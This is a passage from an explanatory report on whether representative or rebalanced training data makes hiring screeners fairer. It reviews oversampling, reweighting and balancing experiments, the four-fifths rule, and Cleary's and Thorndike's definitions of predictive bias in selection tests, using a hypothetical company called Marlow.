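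The predictors were part of the problem. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available information explained men's salaries in these jobs better than women's, and that dividing managers into more specific categories could help.

Marlow couldn't directly measure how its gap divides into the three parts, because the definitions of bias and noise refer to the best possible model, which *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out developers typically don't have. Developers can still train on a quarter, a half and all of their records and see whether the gap keeps closing. If the gap has stopped closing, more of the same data probably won't help. None of this applies to wrong labels, which Chen and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

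### When does a group's share matter?

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that raising a group's share of the training data, for example by replacing some records of men with records of women, often does not make a model more accurate for that group. They used four datasets: handwritten digits coloured red or green, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments that the model had to sort into toxic and harmless. For each dataset, they trained a model on a random sample and then trained it further on 11 files of equal size, in which one group's share went from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points.

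Alloula and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share of the training data rose. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy was 14 percentage points higher when the data came entirely from the group than when it included no one from the group. When they retrained the whole model, the average slope for sex was 0.004 in the X-rays and 0.058 in the skin photographs, so the same characteristic can matter in one task and hardly at all in another. The first round of training had already included every group, which makes these effects smaller than they might otherwise be. When they trained models from scratch, the pattern was the same but stronger.

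Across the datasets, none of three common explanations reliably accounted for which groups gained most: that the group was rare in the original data, that the original model did badly on it, or that one label was much more common than the other within it. However, the model's initial accuracy on a group correlated significantly with the group's sensitivity in the X-rays and the comments, as did label imbalance in the comments.

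Alloula and colleagues propose an explanation based on how the model represents groups. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called its representation, and bases its answer on those numbers. They argue that balance matters when cases with the same label have different representations depending on their group. In the digits experiment, the model classified digits as odd or even. Red and green digits had nearly the same representations, and the model still performed well on a colour that was missing from the later training. The representations of digits below five and digits from five up were further apart, and accuracy on either set fell sharply when the training data contained few of them.

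The same relationship held in the other three datasets. Alloula and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty for separating groups. The separation fell by about 13%, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This suggests a causal link, though the effect was already tiny without the penalty.

They also prove a limit on how much the groups' shares of the training data can matter. Their theorem compares two models that sort cases into two classes using the same fixed representation. The models differ only in their final step, which developers trained on two data sets that are alike except for the groups' shares. The theorem assumes that, among cases with the same true label, the two groups' chances of falling in any given set of representations differ by at most ε. Each group's accuracy can then differ between the models by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy,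 provided both are tested on the same population. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by one point, neither group's accuracy can differ by more than five points. The theorem shows that balancing the data can't do much when the groups' representations are similar, but it doesn't show that balancing helps when they are very different.

This suggests a cheap check that a company building a screener on a general-purpose model could run before it collects more data. In two large radiology models, Alloula and colleagues correctly predicted that balancing the data by type of X-ray would help, by two or three percentage points, and that balancing it by sex or race would do little. They also warn that others could misuse the method to justify not collecting data on marginalised groups.

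### Records from elsewhere and balanced outcomes

Marlow may have to get its extra records from another company. Hospitals face the same problem when they pool patient data, and *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) shows that adding another hospital's records can lower a model's accuracy, including for the worst-served group. The added records help by making the dataset larger but hurt by coming from a different setting, and either effect can outweigh the other.

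Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied accuracy for ethnic groups using data from 12 American hospitals. They started with 1,000 intensive-care records from one hospital and added 1,000 from another. They found no statistically significant relationship between raising a group's share of the data and improving accuracy for that group. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy for White and for Black patients, and nearly every one reduced it for patients classed as "Other". Accuracy was more closely related to whether the model predicted the outcome about as often as it occurred in the group. In hiring, adding records from a sister company with stricter recruiters could make the predicted and actual rates diverge.

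Equal headcounts also leave any link between group and outcome intact. The word "netball" counted against Marlow's applicants because recruiters had passed only 30% of women. In a file with 8,000 of each sex, 31% of the people who mention netball have passed and 42% of the others, so the word still lowers an applicant's score. Developers can go further and balance outcomes within groups. If Marlow deleted 3,200 rejected women at random, half of the women in the file would have passed, as half of the men did, and netball would predict nothing. (The file would then be less representative of what happened to Marlow's applicants.)

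Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, work out when this stronger kind of balancing succeeds. They separate the information in the predictors that is causally connected only to the outcome from the information connected to the group. Balancing yields an accurate model that doesn't depend on the link between group and outcome if two conditions hold in the balanced data. The information connected only to the outcome must include everything useful for predicting the outcome, and it must not differ by group among people with the same outcome.

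Schrouff and colleagues ran an experiment that met these conditions. A model had to sort digits into low and high, and the colour of a strip across the image usually indicated the answer. They tested it on images where the colour was no longer a clue. Balancing raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 38% to 84%. When they added a second clue, a green cross whose position was also linked to the answer, and balanced only for colour, accuracy on the worst-served group was 56%. When the colour depended on the digit as well as the group, so that the two could not be separated, accuracy on the worst-served group was zero.

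Marlow could easily have both problems. Its recruiters may have marked down foreign degrees as well as women, and balancing the data by sex alone would leave the penalty for foreign degrees in place. Availability for night shifts may matter to the job and also differ by sex, which would make it both a relevant qualification and a proxy for sex.

The effect of balancing also depends on whether the label shapes the input or the input shapes the label. A digit determines what its image looks like, but a recruiter decides after reading a résumé. Hiring therefore resembles another of Schrouff and colleagues' tasks, predicting from a product review's text whether readers found it helpful. Balancing made that model much less dependent on an artificial group marker, but it was right only 57% of the time on data like its training set, compared with 66% for a model that could still use the marker.

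None of these experiments on group shares and balancing uses hiring data. The closest dataset is the census income data, but earning more than $50,000 is not the same as being good at a job. The experiments show that extra records can help a group a great deal or not at all, but Marlow can't predict from them which will happen. Hickman and colleagues' experiment with real job applicants is more direct evidence.

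### Equal accuracy and equal selection rates

Nearly all of this research measures whether a model is equally accurate for different groups, but the four-fifths rule compares the share of each group that passes. Chouldechova and Roth list equal selection rates and equal error rates as separate definitions of fairness, and a model can easily satisfy one without the other.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to Marlow, and that 60 of the men and 40 of the women would be good agents. The screener is right about 90% of the good candidates and 90% of the poor ones, whatever their sex. It passes

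men: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58

women: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42

The model is 90% accurate for both sexes and makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for both. Its adverse impact ratio is still 42 ÷ 58 = .72, below the .80 threshold.

More data could make the ratio worse. With the same applicants, but different levels of accuracy, the results are:

| Accuracy for both sexes | Men passed | Women passed | Adverse impact ratio |
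|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54 | 46 | .85 |
| 90% | 58 | 42 | .72 |
| 100% | 60 | 40 | .67 |

A poor screener passes the four-fifths test here because its mistakes narrow the gap between the groups' selection rates. As it improves, its decisions come closer to the labels, and the gap widens toward the one in the labels. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) proves the limiting case, that a model with no errors on its data has exactly the same gap in selection rates as the labels. If Marlow collected enough representative records to raise accuracy from 70% to 90% for everyone, its screener would go from meeting the four-fifths rule to failing it.

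## What happened when researchers rebalanced hiring data?

The experiment by Hickman and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of rebalancing on real job applicants. The employer they studied had passed 60% of its White applicants, 46% of its Black applicants and 37% of its Hispanic applicants to the next stage. The researchers changed these pass rates in the training data, and in some versions the group sizes too, then measured the selection rates of the resulting models.

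Each applicant had answered five interview questions on video and completed a survey with 16 scales for traits such as sociability and work ethic. Software transcribed the video answers. The models were trained to predict whether the employer had passed or rejected each applicant. Hickman and colleagues turned the transcripts into numbers in six ways and scored the survey in two ways. They also made six combinations of transcript and survey data, for a total of 14 sets of predictors, none of which included race. They tried each set with 11 learning algorithms so that the result wouldn't depend on any one of them.

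The researchers split the applicants into three parts with almost the same ethnic mix and pass rates, trained each model on two parts and tested it on the third. The unaltered training data was already representative of the applicants each model was tested on. When the most accurate model passed the top half of the test applicants, it selected Black applicants at .715 times the White rate and Hispanic applicants at .611 times. The employer's own ratios were .77 and .62, so the model trained on representative data reproduced the employer's gap and slightly widened it for Black applicants.

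### Copied and synthetic records

Oversampling means including some training records more than once, so they count for more. Hickman and colleagues used it to control the adverse impact ratio in the training data, which they set at .60, .80, 1.00, 1.20 or 1.40 for both minority groups. To get .60, they removed some of the Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed. For the higher ratios, they added extra records of Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed.

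Rebalancing can require many extra records. The full sample included roughly 325 Black applicants who had passed and 380 who had not. If those 380 stay in the data, matching the 60% pass rate of White applicants requires 570 passes, 245 more than the sample has. A ratio of 1.40 between the Black and White pass rates means a Black pass rate of 84%, which requires nearly 2,000 passes, so each successful Black applicant is counted about six times.

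Some of the extra records were exact copies and others were synthetic. A model trained on repeated records of the same few people may learn their peculiarities, and synthetic records are meant to reduce this risk. Hickman and colleagues made them with SMOTE, a standard technique that picks a random point between a real record and a similar one of the same kind. Say one successful applicant scored 60 for sociability and 70 for work ethic, and a similar one scored 70 and 80. A synthetic applicant three tenths of the way from the first to the second would score 63 and 73.

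Copies and synthetic records had similar effects on selection rates. Hickman and colleagues find something "uncanny" about training a hiring model on invented applicants and think it might be hard to explain to a jury, so they see this result as good news for employers who would rather use copies.

The researchers tested every ratio with copied records and with synthetic ones, both with and without making the groups equal in size. Including the models trained on unaltered data, this made 3,234 versions. They trained each version three times, once for each part of the data, for a total of 9,702 models.

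### Selection rates after rebalancing

The table compares the most accurate model for each type of predictor before and after Hickman and colleagues equalised the pass rates in its training data. Accuracy is the share of test applicants for whom the model's decision matched the employer's. Rejecting every applicant would give an accuracy of .506.

| Predictors | Pass rates in training data | Accuracy | Black/White ratio | Hispanic/White ratio |
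|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Unaltered | .602 | .627 | .674 |
| Survey | Equal | .587 | .715 | .720 |
| Interviews | Unaltered | .696 | .712 | .625 |
| Interviews | Equal | .697 | .742 | .647 |
| Both | Unaltered | .706 | .715 | .611 |
| Both | Equal | .693 | .747 | .649 |

With both types of predictor, rebalancing closed only about a tenth of the gap between the original ratios and 1.00. The accuracy figures mean that the model agreed with the employer on 693 of every 1,000 applicants instead of 706.

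Reversing the gap in the training data didn't get the best models past the four-fifths threshold either. When Black and Hispanic applicants passed at 1.4 times the White rate in training, the model with both types of predictor had a ratio for all non-White applicants that was .100 higher, up from .688 to about .79, and its accuracy fell by .027.

Less accurate models often had better ratios. The average interview model trained on unaltered data classified 62.5% of applicants correctly and had a non-White/White ratio of .844, while the most accurate one classified 69.6% correctly and had a ratio of .695. This fits the earlier calculation in which a poor screener passed the four-fifths test. Most employers would pick the most accurate model and so get one of the worse ratios.

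A stricter cut-off also made the ratios worse. When the interview models passed only the top tenth of applicants, their average ratio was .729. Training them on data with equal pass rates raised it to .756.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) published this experiment and two others, one on penalties for group differences during training, in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*. They conclude that machine learning is unlikely to resolve adverse impact but may help employers find incremental improvements.

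### Equal group sizes

Equalising pass rates goes further than a representativeness rule requires, because Marlow could comply using records in which recruiters passed 50% of men and 30% of women.

The versions with equal group sizes are closer to what a rule about data can require. Equalising group sizes as well as adjusting pass rates usually raised the adverse impact ratios by only about .01. Hickman and colleagues caution that this may understate the effect of equal sizes, because adjusting the pass rates had already changed the group sizes. Equalising the pass rates, for example, left more Black records than White ones.

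The researchers didn't test equal group sizes with the original pass rates. The closest version had equal group sizes and a training ratio of .80, which is close to the employer's own ratio for Black applicants. In that version, the average non-White/White ratio was .844 for the interview models and .782 for the models with both types of predictor, the same as with unaltered data. For the survey models, it rose from .736 to .754. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equal group sizes, because a training ratio of .80 also raises the Hispanic pass rate from 37% to 48%, but that increase should have raised the average ratios.

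One likely reason is that the models were already about equally accurate for each group, so there was almost no accuracy gap for extra records to close. With both types of predictor and unaltered data, they made correct predictions for an average of about 63.6% of White applicants, 62.8% of Black applicants and 63.9% of Hispanic applicants.

Balancing can help more where accuracy differs between groups. Hickman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan, Huang and Soleymani (2020), *Mitigating biases in multimodal personality assessment*, on software that rates people's personality and hireability from video interviews. Yan and colleagues copied real records until the groups had equal sizes and equal average outcomes. This narrowed the differences in accuracy between men and women and between racial groups, and made a person's group harder to infer from the software's scores. Hickman and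 colleagues describe the reduction in accuracy differences as small, and Yan and colleagues' results do not show how selection rates would change.

Putra, Azizah and Mawalim (2024) report a more encouraging result, also for video interviews. They used adversarial reweighting, in which a second model identifies the kinds of records that the first gets wrong and gives them more weight in training. The method doesn't require data on anyone's sex or ethnicity. Both fairness and performance improved, so rebalancing doesn't always reduce accuracy.

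### Why the effect was so small

A hiring model that isn't given an applicant's race can score only what the applicant said or did, and rebalancing the training data doesn't change new applicants' answers. Suppose 200 majority and 200 minority applicants take a typing test at Marlow, and 120 of the majority and 80 of the minority get a high mark. Recruiters pass 90% of applicants with a high mark and 15% of those with a low one, regardless of group. They therefore pass 120 majority applicants (60%) and 90 minority applicants (45%).

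To equalise the pass rates, Marlow adds 75 records of successful minority applicants, 60 with high marks and 15 with low ones. The share of people who passed then changes as follows:

| | High mark | Low mark |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 90% | 15% |
| Rebalanced training data | 92% | 21% |

A high mark on the test still predicts success far better than a low one, so the screener will pass applicants with high marks. With either training file, if the next applicants score as these did, it will pass 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority, a ratio of .67.

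Rebalancing weakens predictors that matter only because they reveal someone's group, like the word "netball" on a résumé. The small effect in the experiment suggests that the models relied more on answers that worked like the typing test, whether or not those answers were related to job performance.

Hickman and colleagues suspect that even these small effects are larger than they would be with more accurate models. Their models weren't very accurate, probably because they had few kinds of predictors and only 2,501 applicants, while companies may have tens of thousands. Consistent with this, rebalancing raised the Black/White ratio by .088 in the best survey model, which was right about only 60% of applicants, and by .030 in the best interview model. They also studied only one employer, and the differences between groups in applicants' answers might be larger or smaller at another.

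### When the model knows an applicant's group

Rebalancing can do much more if group membership is one of the predictors. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a method that gives each training record a weight instead of copying it:

weight = (group's share of records × outcome's share of records) ÷ share of records with both

In Marlow's original file, women make up 20% of the records, 46% of all applicants passed, and women who passed make up 6% of the records. Each successful woman gets a weight of 0.20 × 0.46 ÷ 0.06 = 1.53. Rejected women get 0.77, successful men 0.92 and rejected men 1.08. After weighting, the pass rate is 46% for each sex, but men still count for 8,000 records and women for 2,000.

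Ionescu and colleagues had medical predictions in mind, but they compare one of their simulated conditions to résumé selection. It has two groups of equal size, in which 7% and 10% of people have the outcome the model is meant to predict. Across 3,000 repetitions, reweighting raised the first group's selection rate from 4.7% to 5.8% and lowered the second's from 8.5% to 7.5%. This raised the adverse impact ratio from .56 to .78.

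The effect is this large because their models used group membership as a predictor, while the other predictors were unrelated to it. Reweighting then amounts to adding a fixed amount to everyone's score in one group and subtracting a fixed amount in the other. Ionescu and colleagues derive the size of the shift for logistic regression, a common type of formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes:

shift in log-odds = log-odds of passing overall − log-odds of passing in the group

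The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. With Marlow's pass rates, the log-odds shift by +0.69 for women and −0.16 for men. If the original model gave a woman and a man a 40% chance each, the new one would give her 57% and him 36%. Marlow would then be scoring applicants by sex, which US law probably forbids.

Rebalancing changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points in the simulations, but it changed which people the model got wrong. The labels in these simulations were correct, and in the condition that resembles résumé selection, the model's miss rate among people it should have selected from the second group rose by 5.3 percentage points. When the group with the higher rate was a minority of 20%, the increase was 6.1 points, because the overall pass rate is then closer to the majority's and the minority's scores have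 to move further. A company that checked only accuracy and the gap in selection rates would see a smaller gap and almost no change in accuracy, but not the additional missed candidates.

### Balanced groups with biased decisions

In *Study of the influence of a biased database*, Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025) simulated recruitments in which they knew who the best candidate was. Their training data covered 5,000 recruitments, each with five candidates for one job. Every candidate had five job-relevant scores, five traits that could lead to discrimination, and five proxies that correlated with those traits.

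In the versions with yes-or-no traits, each candidate had a 50% chance of having each trait, so the groups were balanced from the start. The test candidates came from the same simulated population as the training candidates.

Wang and colleagues then distorted the outcomes. In some versions, the recruiter moved candidates with too few favoured traits to the bottom of the list, however good they were. In others, candidates did worse on tests than their ability warranted because they feared confirming a stereotype. Five common algorithms learned from these outcomes and then tried to pick the best candidate in 500 new recruitments. After training on undistorted outcomes, they could do so about 97% of the time. In the worst cases with distorted outcomes, this fell to about 55%. (Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time.)

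Wang and colleagues also compared files that included the traits that led to discrimination with anonymised files that omitted them. When the distortion was severe and the other details correlated only weakly with those traits, removing the traits improved predictions by about 25% on average. When the correlation was .8, removing them made little difference, because the algorithms used the correlated details instead.

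They warn that under-representation can harm candidates too, but they didn't vary group sizes. The simulation does show that balanced, representative data can still produce a bad screener if the recorded decisions are bad enough.

### Synthetic résumés and language models

Much of the newer research uses synthetic résumés. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) explains that most data sets in hiring research aren't public, because real résumés contain sensitive information.

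Peña, Serna and colleagues introduced FairCVdb, a widely used set of 24,000 invented applicants, in *Bias in Multimodal AI* (2020). According to *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), which uses the set to study language models for recruitment, each applicant has a "blind" score that depends only on qualifications and labour sector, with weights chosen by human resources experts. The set also includes scores with a deliberate gender or ethnicity bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) describes the applicants as balanced across gender, ethnicity and occupational sector, and trains every model on the gender-biased scores because real recruitment records would usually contain biased labels. Having equal numbers of men and women doesn't remove the bias in these scores, so the researchers can use the set to study it.

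Synthetic records also have the same limits as the real records they are based on. Saldivar and colleagues modelled 1,730 synthetic CVs on 1,211 donated by volunteers. Half of the donated CVs came from women, but people in computing, engineering and office work were over-represented, probably because the donation campaign ran online. The synthetic CVs are supposed to resemble the donated ones, so they would be a poor guide to applicants for warehouse jobs, however many a company generated. Similarly, if Marlow turned 150 real records of minority applicants into 3,000 synthetic ones, its file would match its applicant pool but contain no information about anyone new.

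Developers can also rebalance the text that a language model learns from. In counterfactual data augmentation, they take a sentence about a man, write the same sentence about a woman, and train the model further on both. Simple swaps can produce unrealistic text, so in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and Liu (2026) added context and filtered out poor examples. This reduced bias on standard tests without making the model worse at language. Those tests measure gender bias in language models generally, not in choices between applicants.

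*CLIP the Bias* (2024) tests a more thorough kind of balancing on models that learn from images and text together. Its method equalises the numbers of men and women in the data and also removes the link between gender and occupation. In a comparison on a simpler yes-or-no prediction task, the method reduced bias about as well as other ways of altering the data, without harming the model's quality. It didn't do better than methods that change the training procedure or adjust the finished model's decisions.

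### Job performance

None of these experiments tracked how applicants did on the job. In Hickman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy meant agreement with the employer's screening decisions, so when the most accurate model became less accurate after rebalancing, it may have passed weaker applicants or good ones the employer had overlooked. Hickman and colleagues consider validity and predictive bias more important than agreement with past decisions, but they had no workplace outcomes to measure either.

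Some indirect evidence suggests that the survey predicts performance. In the vendor's studies of other workers, combined survey scores correlated weakly with supervisors' ratings, from .16 for warehouse workers to .25 for manual labourers. These correlations don't show how well a rebalanced model would perform.

Marlow could find out by running its original and rebalanced screeners side by side and hiring some of the applicants whom only one of them passes. If those the rebalanced screener passed resolved as many calls as those the original passed, the lost accuracy would not have made Marlow's hires worse.

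## If the data are representative and the labels sound, do selection rates still differ?

Suppose Marlow corrects every fault described so far. Its 16,000 training records match its applicants, and its label accurately counts the calls each agent later resolved. The screener may still pass one group much more often than another, because the groups' average scores can differ. The gap in pass rates can be much larger than the gap in how well the two groups would do the job.

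Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1960s using selection tests, which include reasoning tests, structured interviews and other standard ways of assessing applicants. If Marlow gives every applicant the same 40 reasoning questions and counts the correct answers, it needs no training data, so missing records can't explain a gap in the scores.

### From a score gap to a gap in pass rates

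Psychologists express the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations and call it d. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, averages of 70 and 67 give a d of .3. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d and the cut-off together determine the pass rates:

lower-scoring group's pass rate = 1 − Φ(z + d)

z is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the majority's average. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When Marlow passes the top half of the majority, z is 0, so a gap of 1.0 gives the minority a pass rate of 1 − Φ(1.0) = .16. When it passes only the top tenth of the majority, z is 1.28.

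| Score gap (d) | Pass rate if 50% of the majority pass | Adverse impact ratio | Pass rate if 10% of the majority pass | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | .32 | 1.1% | .11 |
| 0.3 | 38% | .76 | 5.7% | .57 |

A gap of .3 standard deviations is modest, since 38% of the lower-scoring group still score above the majority's average, but it fails the four-fifths rule at both cut-offs. To meet the rule, Marlow would need a gap of no more than about .25 if it passed half of the majority, .12 if it passed a tenth, and .70 if it passed 90%.

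Some real gaps are much larger than .3. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a gap of .79 standard deviations between White and Black test takers on general cognitive ability tests. With that gap, an employer that passed half of its White applicants would pass 21% of its Black applicants, a ratio of .43.

A score gap is a measured difference between two averages. Researchers disagree about its causes, but pass rates are calculated the same way whatever the cause. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, mention evidence that admissions test scores are related to socioeconomic status. They also discuss how generations of exclusion and segregation may have led some minority test takers to doubt that good scores will be rewarded, and how stereotype threat, the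 worry about confirming a stereotype, can lower scores. Tomeh and Sackett (2022), in *On the Continued Misinterpretation of Stereotype Threat*, accept that stereotype threat affects scores but argue that it doesn't account for the whole gap between Black and White test takers.

### Cleary's test of predictive bias

An accurate test can still produce a score gap, because the groups may also differ in their later performance. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that in 1968 the psychologist T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if using the same line to predict everyone's performance from their scores gave predictions that were consistently too high or too low for one group. She compared Black and white students' SAT scores with their grades at three colleges and found little evidence of such bias.

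To apply her test, Marlow would fit this equation to the records of its employees:

performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

"Group" is 0 for men and 1 for women. The coefficient b₂ is the difference in intercept, which raises or lowers the whole line for women. The coefficient b₃ is the difference in slope, which changes how much women's predicted performance rises with each extra point on the test. If both are zero, men and women with the same score perform equally well on average, and the test has no predictive bias.

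Suppose the line for men is 30 + 0.5 × score. If the women's line starts five points higher (b₂ = 5) and has the same slope (b₃ = 0), women outperform men by five points at every score, and a common line will underpredict their performance. If b₂ is 20 and b₃ is −0.3, women outperform men by five points at a score of 50 but do seven points worse at a score of 90, with the lines crossing at about 67. A difference in slope can therefore disadvantage women at one cut-off and favour them at another.

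Researchers usually begin by asking whether adding both group terms improves the predictions at all. They then test the slope and the intercept separately.

When the slopes are equal, the average error depends on three numbers: the score gap, the performance gap and the test's validity, which is the correlation between scores and performance. Measure scores and performance in standard deviations and set the majority's averages to zero. The other group's average score is then minus the score gap, so the majority's line predicts an average performance of minus the validity times the score gap. Their actual average is minus the performance gap. Subtracting the actual average from the predicted one gives

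average overprediction = performance gap − validity × score gap

A negative result means underprediction. For an example with real figures, the performance gap can come from the National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, a chapter of a 1989 report on an employment test. It cites a review in which race correlated about .20 with performance, whether employers measured performance by ratings or more objectively. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to a gap of about .41 standard deviations. Taking the cognitive test gap of .79 and Sackett and colleagues' validity estimate of .31 gives

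.41 − .31 × .79 = .41 − .24 = .17

The test would overpredict Black workers' performance by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Despite this apparent advantage, it would have a severe adverse impact on Black applicants, passing 21% of them when it passes half of the White applicants.

The amount of overprediction depends heavily on the test's validity. An older validity estimate of .51 would leave an overprediction of .01, which is practically no bias. A weaker test accounts for less of a given performance gap, so more of the gap appears as overprediction.

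### Do tests overpredict minority workers' performance?

The National Academies' committee analysed 72 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test that the US Employment Service used to refer people to jobs. Each study included at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority employees. The slopes of the two groups' regression lines, which predict job performance from test scores, differed significantly in only two studies. Among the other 70, the intercepts differed in 26. The nonminority intercept was higher in 25 of those, so the nonminority line would have overpredicted Black employees' performance.

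When the committee fitted a common line to everyone in each study, it found little underprediction. The line typically overpredicted performance by .13 standard deviations for Black employees with an average score for their group. The overprediction was .18 for those scoring one standard deviation higher and .05 for those scoring one standard deviation lower. The committee warned that supervisors' ratings, the measure of performance in most of the studies, might be biased.

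Slope differences may be more common than studies have found. In the National Academies' data, the slope was steeper for nonminority employees in 47 of the 72 studies, more often than chance would explain, but the studies were too small to establish a difference individually. Aguinis and colleagues argue that this problem is general, citing several reviews of validation research in which the typical study had only about 70 to 110 participants.

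Even very large studies can miss a difference in slope. Aguinis and colleagues examined a 1999 study of 17,020 White and 1,212 Black workers, in which the validity was .15 for White workers and .10 for Black workers. They calculate that the study had a 10% chance of detecting a slope difference of the size estimated from its data. An 80% chance would have required about 90,000 White and 32,000 Black workers and much more reliable performance ratings. They estimate that ignoring the difference would have wrongly denied jobs to about 250 of the 1,212 Black workers.

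Balanced data would help here, even if they didn't change the screener. The power of such a comparison depends on the harmonic mean of the two group sizes, which is never more than twice the size of the smaller group. A file with 9,500 younger and 500 older workers is about as useful for comparing their averages as one with 950 of each. A balanced file of 10,000 workers has 5,000 of each, so Marlow could detect a much smaller predictive bias.

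Aguinis and colleagues also object that Cleary's method tends to exaggerate overprediction, because test scores contain random error. Suppose two groups have average skills of 70 and 60, and skill determines performance in the same way in both. The test has a reliability of .80, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences in skill. For people who score 65, the best estimate of skill lies between that score and their group's average. It is 70 + .8 × (65 − 70) = 66 for the higher-scoring group and 60 + .8 × (65 − 60) = 64 for the other. A single regression line for both groups will therefore overpredict the lower-scoring group's performance, even though equally skilled people perform equally well.

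Aguinis and colleagues calculate that in one scenario with this reliability, a score gap of 1.0 and a sample of 1,500, the usual test would report an intercept difference 46% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, even if this error were the only cause. Still, employers can observe only the score. At a score of 65, the lower group in the example really would perform slightly worse, so the employer's prediction for that group would be too high. The error matters more for explaining the overprediction. Here, the overprediction gives no reason to think that test scores mean less for equally skilled members of one group.

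Berry and Zhao (2015) responded to this criticism in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*. They calculated the intercept difference from estimates that combined many studies, rather than using the disputed significance test. Cognitive tests still typically overpredicted Black workers' performance, in both simple and complex jobs and whether or not the slopes differed.

*Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* describes an exception among 972 employees of a clothing manufacturer whose performance the researchers measured objectively. Test scores correlated more strongly with performance among Black employees than among White employees, so a common cut-off would underpredict how well Black applicants would do. This is only one workplace, but the company couldn't conclude from the average result across many others that its own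 test was unbiased.

### The dispute about Hispanic workers

The evidence on Hispanic workers is less settled. In 2020 Berry and colleagues combined separate estimates of the score gap, the performance gap and the validity, and found that cognitive tests underpredicted Hispanic workers' performance by an average of .21 standard deviations. Berry then co-wrote a reanalysis with Sackett and Zhang, *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021), which used 119 studies that each supplied all three numbers and instead found overprediction of .04 to .20.

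The formula helps explain how the sign can change. In an invented example, the performance gap is .15 and the score gap is .80. With a validity of .15, the result is .15 − .12 = .03, a slight overprediction. With a validity of .40, it is .15 − .32 = −.17, a substantial underprediction. Combining numbers from different studies is therefore risky, because the workers in studies with a high validity may differ from those in studies with a small performance gap.

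Much of the disagreement concerns range restriction. Employers tend to hire people with higher scores, so scores vary less among employees than among applicants. The score gap and the validity may therefore be lower in a study of employees than they would be among applicants. Researchers can correct the figures upward only if they know how strongly the employer selected on something related to the test.

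Aguinis and Culpepper (2023) describe how the argument continued in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*. The 2020 analysis used a score gap of .83, while Sackett, Zhang and Berry used .76. They did not correct for range restriction because about 83% of their studies tested current employees and they saw no sign of restriction. Oh and colleagues objected in 2023 that hiring would have restricted the range in these studies unless employers had hired at random or the selection methods were unrelated. Sackett and his co-authors replied that a correction requires information about the original applicants, which is usually missing.

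The reanalysis deserves more weight because it uses all three numbers from the same studies, which is the better method. But its estimate depends on how large a correction the studies need, which their data can't determine. So nobody seems to have firmly established the direction of the bias for Hispanic workers.

Aguinis and Culpepper argue that researchers should spend less time asking whether predictive bias exists and more time explaining it. They analysed the first-year college grades of 29,734 Black and 304,372 White students in 247 college cohorts, and of 35,681 Hispanic and 308,818 White students in 264 cohorts. They compared three models: one regression line for both groups, lines with different intercepts, and lines with different intercepts and slopes. The third fitted best in every cohort.

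This is strong evidence that one line doesn't describe everybody, but it doesn't show that the tests held minority students back, because a small difference in either direction can produce a slightly better fit. Earlier researchers using the same data reported that tests and school grades overpredicted Black students' college grades. College also differs from work in ways that could affect the lines. Aguinis and Culpepper suggest that the lines may differ partly because of mentoring programmes, differences in course difficulty, stress and unequal opportunities.

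### Thorndike's objection

The psychologist Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that a test could meet Cleary's standard and still be unfair to a group. His criterion requires that the number of people a test selects, divided by the number who would succeed, be the same for every group.

The two definitions give very different results when a test is a weak predictor. Take a cognitive test with a validity of .31 and a score gap of .79, and assume that it has no predictive bias. The formula then implies a performance gap of .31 × .79 = .245. Suppose half of the majority applicants would perform well and the employer passes the top half of them. The expected results for 100 applicants from each group are:

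| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Would perform well | 50 | 40 |
| Pass the test | 50 | 21 |
| Pass and would perform well | 30 | 12 |
| Would perform well but fail the test | 20 | 28 |

The minority group has four fifths as many capable applicants as the majority group, but fewer than half as many applicants who pass the test. A capable majority applicant has a 60% chance of passing, compared with about 30% for a capable minority applicant. The test looks fair to the employer because similar shares of those who pass would perform well, 60% in the majority group and 57% in the minority group.

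This happens because the test measures much besides what makes a good employee, and the groups differ more on the test than on the job. An unbiased test with a validity of 1 would have the same gap as job performance, but with a validity of .31, its gap can be more than three times as large.

Richard Darlington, also writing in 1971, put the definitions into one framework. Hutchinson and Mitchell give his formulas as correlations, but they can also be written as the score gap that each definition allows. For the test above:

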